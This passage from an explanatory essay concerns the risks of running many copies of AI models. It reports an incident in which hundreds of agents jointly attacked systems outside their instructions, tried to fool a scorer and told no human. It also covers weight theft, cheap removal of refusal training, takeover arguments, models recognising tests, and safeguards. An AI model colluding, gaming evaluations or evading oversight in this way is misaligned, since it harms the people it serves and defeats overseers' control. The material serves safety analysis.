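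Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in, even though they recognised that it was outside their instructions. MINT Research reports that one agent declined. Between three and six considered telling a human, but none did.

This is roughly what one would expect from copies with the same tendencies. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that an unreleased internal model was the main participant and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. But new agents also found hundreds of others already at work, and may have followed their example. Repeating the test with a mix of unrelated models would help to separate the two explanations.

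The investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the enormous records, and those agents made mistakes, so some details may be wrong. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that one of the models the investigators used had taken part in the attack.

### Dangerous skills and stolen weights

Few people can break into a well-defended computer network, and each can attack only a limited number at a time. Once a model has that skill, its users can run as many copies as they can pay for. What one attacker learns can also spread quickly. In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of agents were using one agent's discovery within hours.

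Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a trick that gets past one copy's refusals will usually work on every other copy. Copying also helps defenders, because a company can have thousands of instances look for weaknesses in its own systems. Which side benefits more depends largely on whether the company can fix those weaknesses before attackers find them.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch how customers use it, close their accounts and retrain the model. It loses this control over a copy that someone steals or that it publishes. Nobody can recall the file, because nobody can prove that every copy has been deleted. Whoever holds a copy can also train it to stop refusing requests. Training InstructGPT to follow instructions took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain it, so undoing such training is likely to take relatively little computation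 too.

Anyone who has a model's weights still needs computers to run it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro fits on a server with eight processors, which a criminal group could rent. Such a server might run between a dozen and a few hundred agents, depending on the chips. Running millions of copies would take hundreds of large racks, which only governments and big companies are likely to have, so a government that stole the weights would add far more copies than a criminal group would.

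In an interview summarised in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano argued that AI laboratories should pause improvements to their training methods until they can protect their weights and research secrets. If China stole a very powerful model partway through its development, he reasoned, an American laboratory that saw the model becoming uncontrollable could no longer risk slowing down.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well the laboratories protect their weights. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, told Rodriguez that security experts at major laboratories, whom he didn't name, think the Chinese government has probably penetrated them already and could take what it wanted. Even protecting the weights perfectly would not stop a rival from distilling some of a model's skill from its answers.

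### Could numbers overpower people?

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argued in 2022 that AI systems wouldn't have to be much smarter than people to defeat them, because enough copies with roughly human abilities could do it. Bengio and colleagues and Christiano have made related arguments about AI that is far more capable than people. The argument needs five premises:

1. AI systems become at least as good as skilled people at the work that would decide a conflict, such as hacking, planning and persuasion.
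2. Their owners run enormous numbers of them.
3. Many of the copies pursue something that conflicts with what people want.
4. The copies can work together without people stopping them in time.
5. They can get whatever they still need from the physical world.

Christiano made his case in the Hinton Lectures, three talks in Toronto in November 2026. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He sees a high risk of this within three years, and thinks the odds would be close to even if companies built AI as fast as they could. In September, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. He calls any such number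 a subjective opinion.

Sienicki and Sienicki stress that evidence for one step in an argument like this doesn't establish the others. If the five premises were independent, someone who gave each a 70% chance would give the conclusion about a 17% chance. But the premises are linked, because systems good enough at planning and persuasion would also find it easier to cooperate unnoticed and get what they need.

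Forecasts of the number of copies vary enormously. Karnofsky calculated that the computers used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. The same calculation for V4-Pro gives at most about 100,000 copies. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects that by about 2027 the computers used to train a model will be able to run millions of instances of it, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano thinks that if progress continues as it has since 2018, there could be billions of AI systems in four years, all better than the best humans at everything.

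#### A large number may achieve little

One reply to the argument is that the number of copies is a poor measure of what they can do. If λ is between 0.5 and 0.7, a million copies working on a single plan achieve only as much as 1,000 to 16,000 workers whose effort is never lost. Extra copies also add nothing if the plan requires an ability that none of them has.

The Hugging Face incident gives this reply some support. Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. But they couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The agents also failed to find a general way to fool the scorer in the period the investigators studied, and OpenAI found that the agents' efforts had not raised their scores.

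However, copies could do much of the work of a takeover attempt separately. Copies that broke into a thousand different companies, or wrote to a million different people, would hardly need to coordinate, so they would waste almost none of their effort. The reply also works much better against Karnofsky's version of the argument than against Christiano's, because if each copy were far better than any human expert at everything, a few thousand workers' worth of effort might be enough for a takeover.

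#### People own the computers

Copies need chips, electricity and cooling, and people control all three. Prakash Narayanan, an AI commentator and former investment banker, relied on this in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, a debate recorded by Shapira. He argued that somebody has to pay for every data centre, so the market will prevent any one AI from taking control of the future. He put the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero".

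Bengio and colleagues accept that an AI system out of human control would depend on human industry for energy and hardware until robots became as skilful and common as people. But they think it could meanwhile influence political leaders, pay people to do tasks, or copy itself to other computers over the internet. Hidden copies would be slow or few, because a data centre that could run millions of them is hard to hide.

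Christiano doubts that the owners could easily switch the computers off. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes him as saying an AI system could recruit human allies and turn people with conflicting goals against one another. If a government tried to shut the system down, ordinary people might not know whether the AI, the government or a technology company was causing the trouble. A shutdown would also disrupt hospitals and banks if they relied on copies of the same model.

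People's control over the hardware limited the Hugging Face attack, though partly by luck. According to MINT Research, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment on July 12, and the investigators think an unrelated process probably ended their runs. Hugging Face cut off the rest the next day. OpenAI had software that could have spotted the attack by monitoring the agents' reasoning, but it wasn't running during these tests. OpenAI says the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Owning the computers protects people only if they notice a problem in time and are willing to act, so a figure of exactly zero is hard to defend.

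#### Copies may not share goals

Copies of one model can also work against one another. A tax firm and a tax office might both use the same model, with one copy defending a deduction and another challenging it. In the vending simulation, agents competed so hard that they earned, on average, less than half of what they earned without rivals.

Kokotajlo worries about the opposite possibility. If there are one to five leading companies, and each runs a million copies of its one to three best models, he thinks that about ten minds will decide almost everything.

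Copies get their general tendencies from training and their particular aims from context, so both pictures can be partly right. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had different tasks, and each began by trying to pass its own. But they all strongly tended to seek a high score, and that was enough to give them a common project.

Christiano considers the incident close to how a takeover attempt would develop, except that the agents didn't see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take full control. The incident is good evidence that many copies will cooperate without permission, but those large exceptions make it much weaker evidence that they will turn against people in general. Greenblatt writes that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans, as opposed to the scorer. Christiano told BetaKit in October that such incidents had so far caused "very small-scale harms",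 but warned that more powerful systems might cause irreversible ones.

### How copying helps safety

A developer can test a saved model's honesty thousands of times, because the model starts each test with no memory of the earlier ones. A firm can't do this with a new employee, who would remember them. If the model misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks, a developer that runs 30,000 tests has a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. With enough computers, the tests could take a day.

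The developer can also replay a failure with one detail changed, which isn't possible with a human employee. Suppose an instance files a tax return that the client hasn't approved. Engineers can restore the instance to the moment before it filed and run it a hundred times from there, then change one sentence in its instructions and run it a hundred times more. If the share of unapproved filings falls from 40% to 2%, the original sentence was probably an important cause.

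According to The Decoder, METR has asked that outside investigators be able to run every model involved in a serious incident and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Wijk and colleagues could read what the agents in the Hugging Face incident had written, but they couldn't run the main model to check whether it would do the same again. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't run it either.

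Once engineers have a fix, they can send it to every copy they control within hours, or go back to an earlier version if the new one is worse. Retraining a thousand employees takes far longer, and some will keep their old habits. But a bad fix spreads just as fast as a good one, so a developer should first give it to a small share of the copies.

Two problems weaken these advantages. Models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, as Christiano warned in his lectures, so 30,000 clean results may show only that a model behaves well in tests. He also argues that penalising a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly. An update that did this would make the cheating harder to find in every copy at once.

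### Safeguards

Developers can protect a model's weights by limiting how fast data can leave the computers that store them. The limit can be low because a model's answers contain far less data than its weights. A rack with 4,140 agents, each writing 30 tokens a second, sends out about 4 megabits of text a second. If the limit were set at that speed, a thief would need about 46 days to copy a model with a trillion weights, instead of 27 minutes over an unrestricted 10-gigabit connection. Compressing the weights to four bits each would cut the 46 days to 12. Anthropic began using limits of this kind in 2025. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their methods for protecting unreleased weights and to report critical safety incidents to the state.

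Rules on running models are less developed. The European Union's main threshold for stricter duties is a training run of 10²⁵ operations, about what V4-Pro took. This threshold covers only the computation used to train a model, regardless of how many copies are later run.

Records of AI systems run at large scale would at least help people investigate incidents. In the first data the Hugging Face investigators received, OpenAI could trace only a quarter of the messages about the attack to the agents that wrote them. With fuller records, the investigators could trace well over 95% of the activity. A computing provider could also record which customers run thousands of agents and why, although this would mean collecting sensitive information about legitimate businesses.

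Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle" because agents will be much more capable in six months. She wants minimum standards for every developer and research into training models that have no motive to cheat. Christiano goes further and would stop training larger and smarter models until companies and governments have reliable ways to slow down later.

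Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI. The Tech (2026), a student newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that one of his proposals is to gather the most powerful computing resources and lock them down. He thinks this would be easier than stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, because advanced chips depend on long and fragile supply chains. A lockdown would also limit the number of copies anyone could run, including from stolen weights, but it would need the agreement of countries competing to build the same technology.

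Most of these measures target a few leading companies. RAND, an American research organisation, argues that governments have to look beyond those companies, because open-weight models and millions of agents have already spread widely and are largely uncontrolled. RAND calls these models and agents a distributed superintelligence, which seems exaggerated, since millions of agents doing unrelated jobs don't add up to one very capable system. But its point about control is sound, because better security at OpenAI would not affect V4-Pro, which anyone can already download, retrain and run on a rented server.
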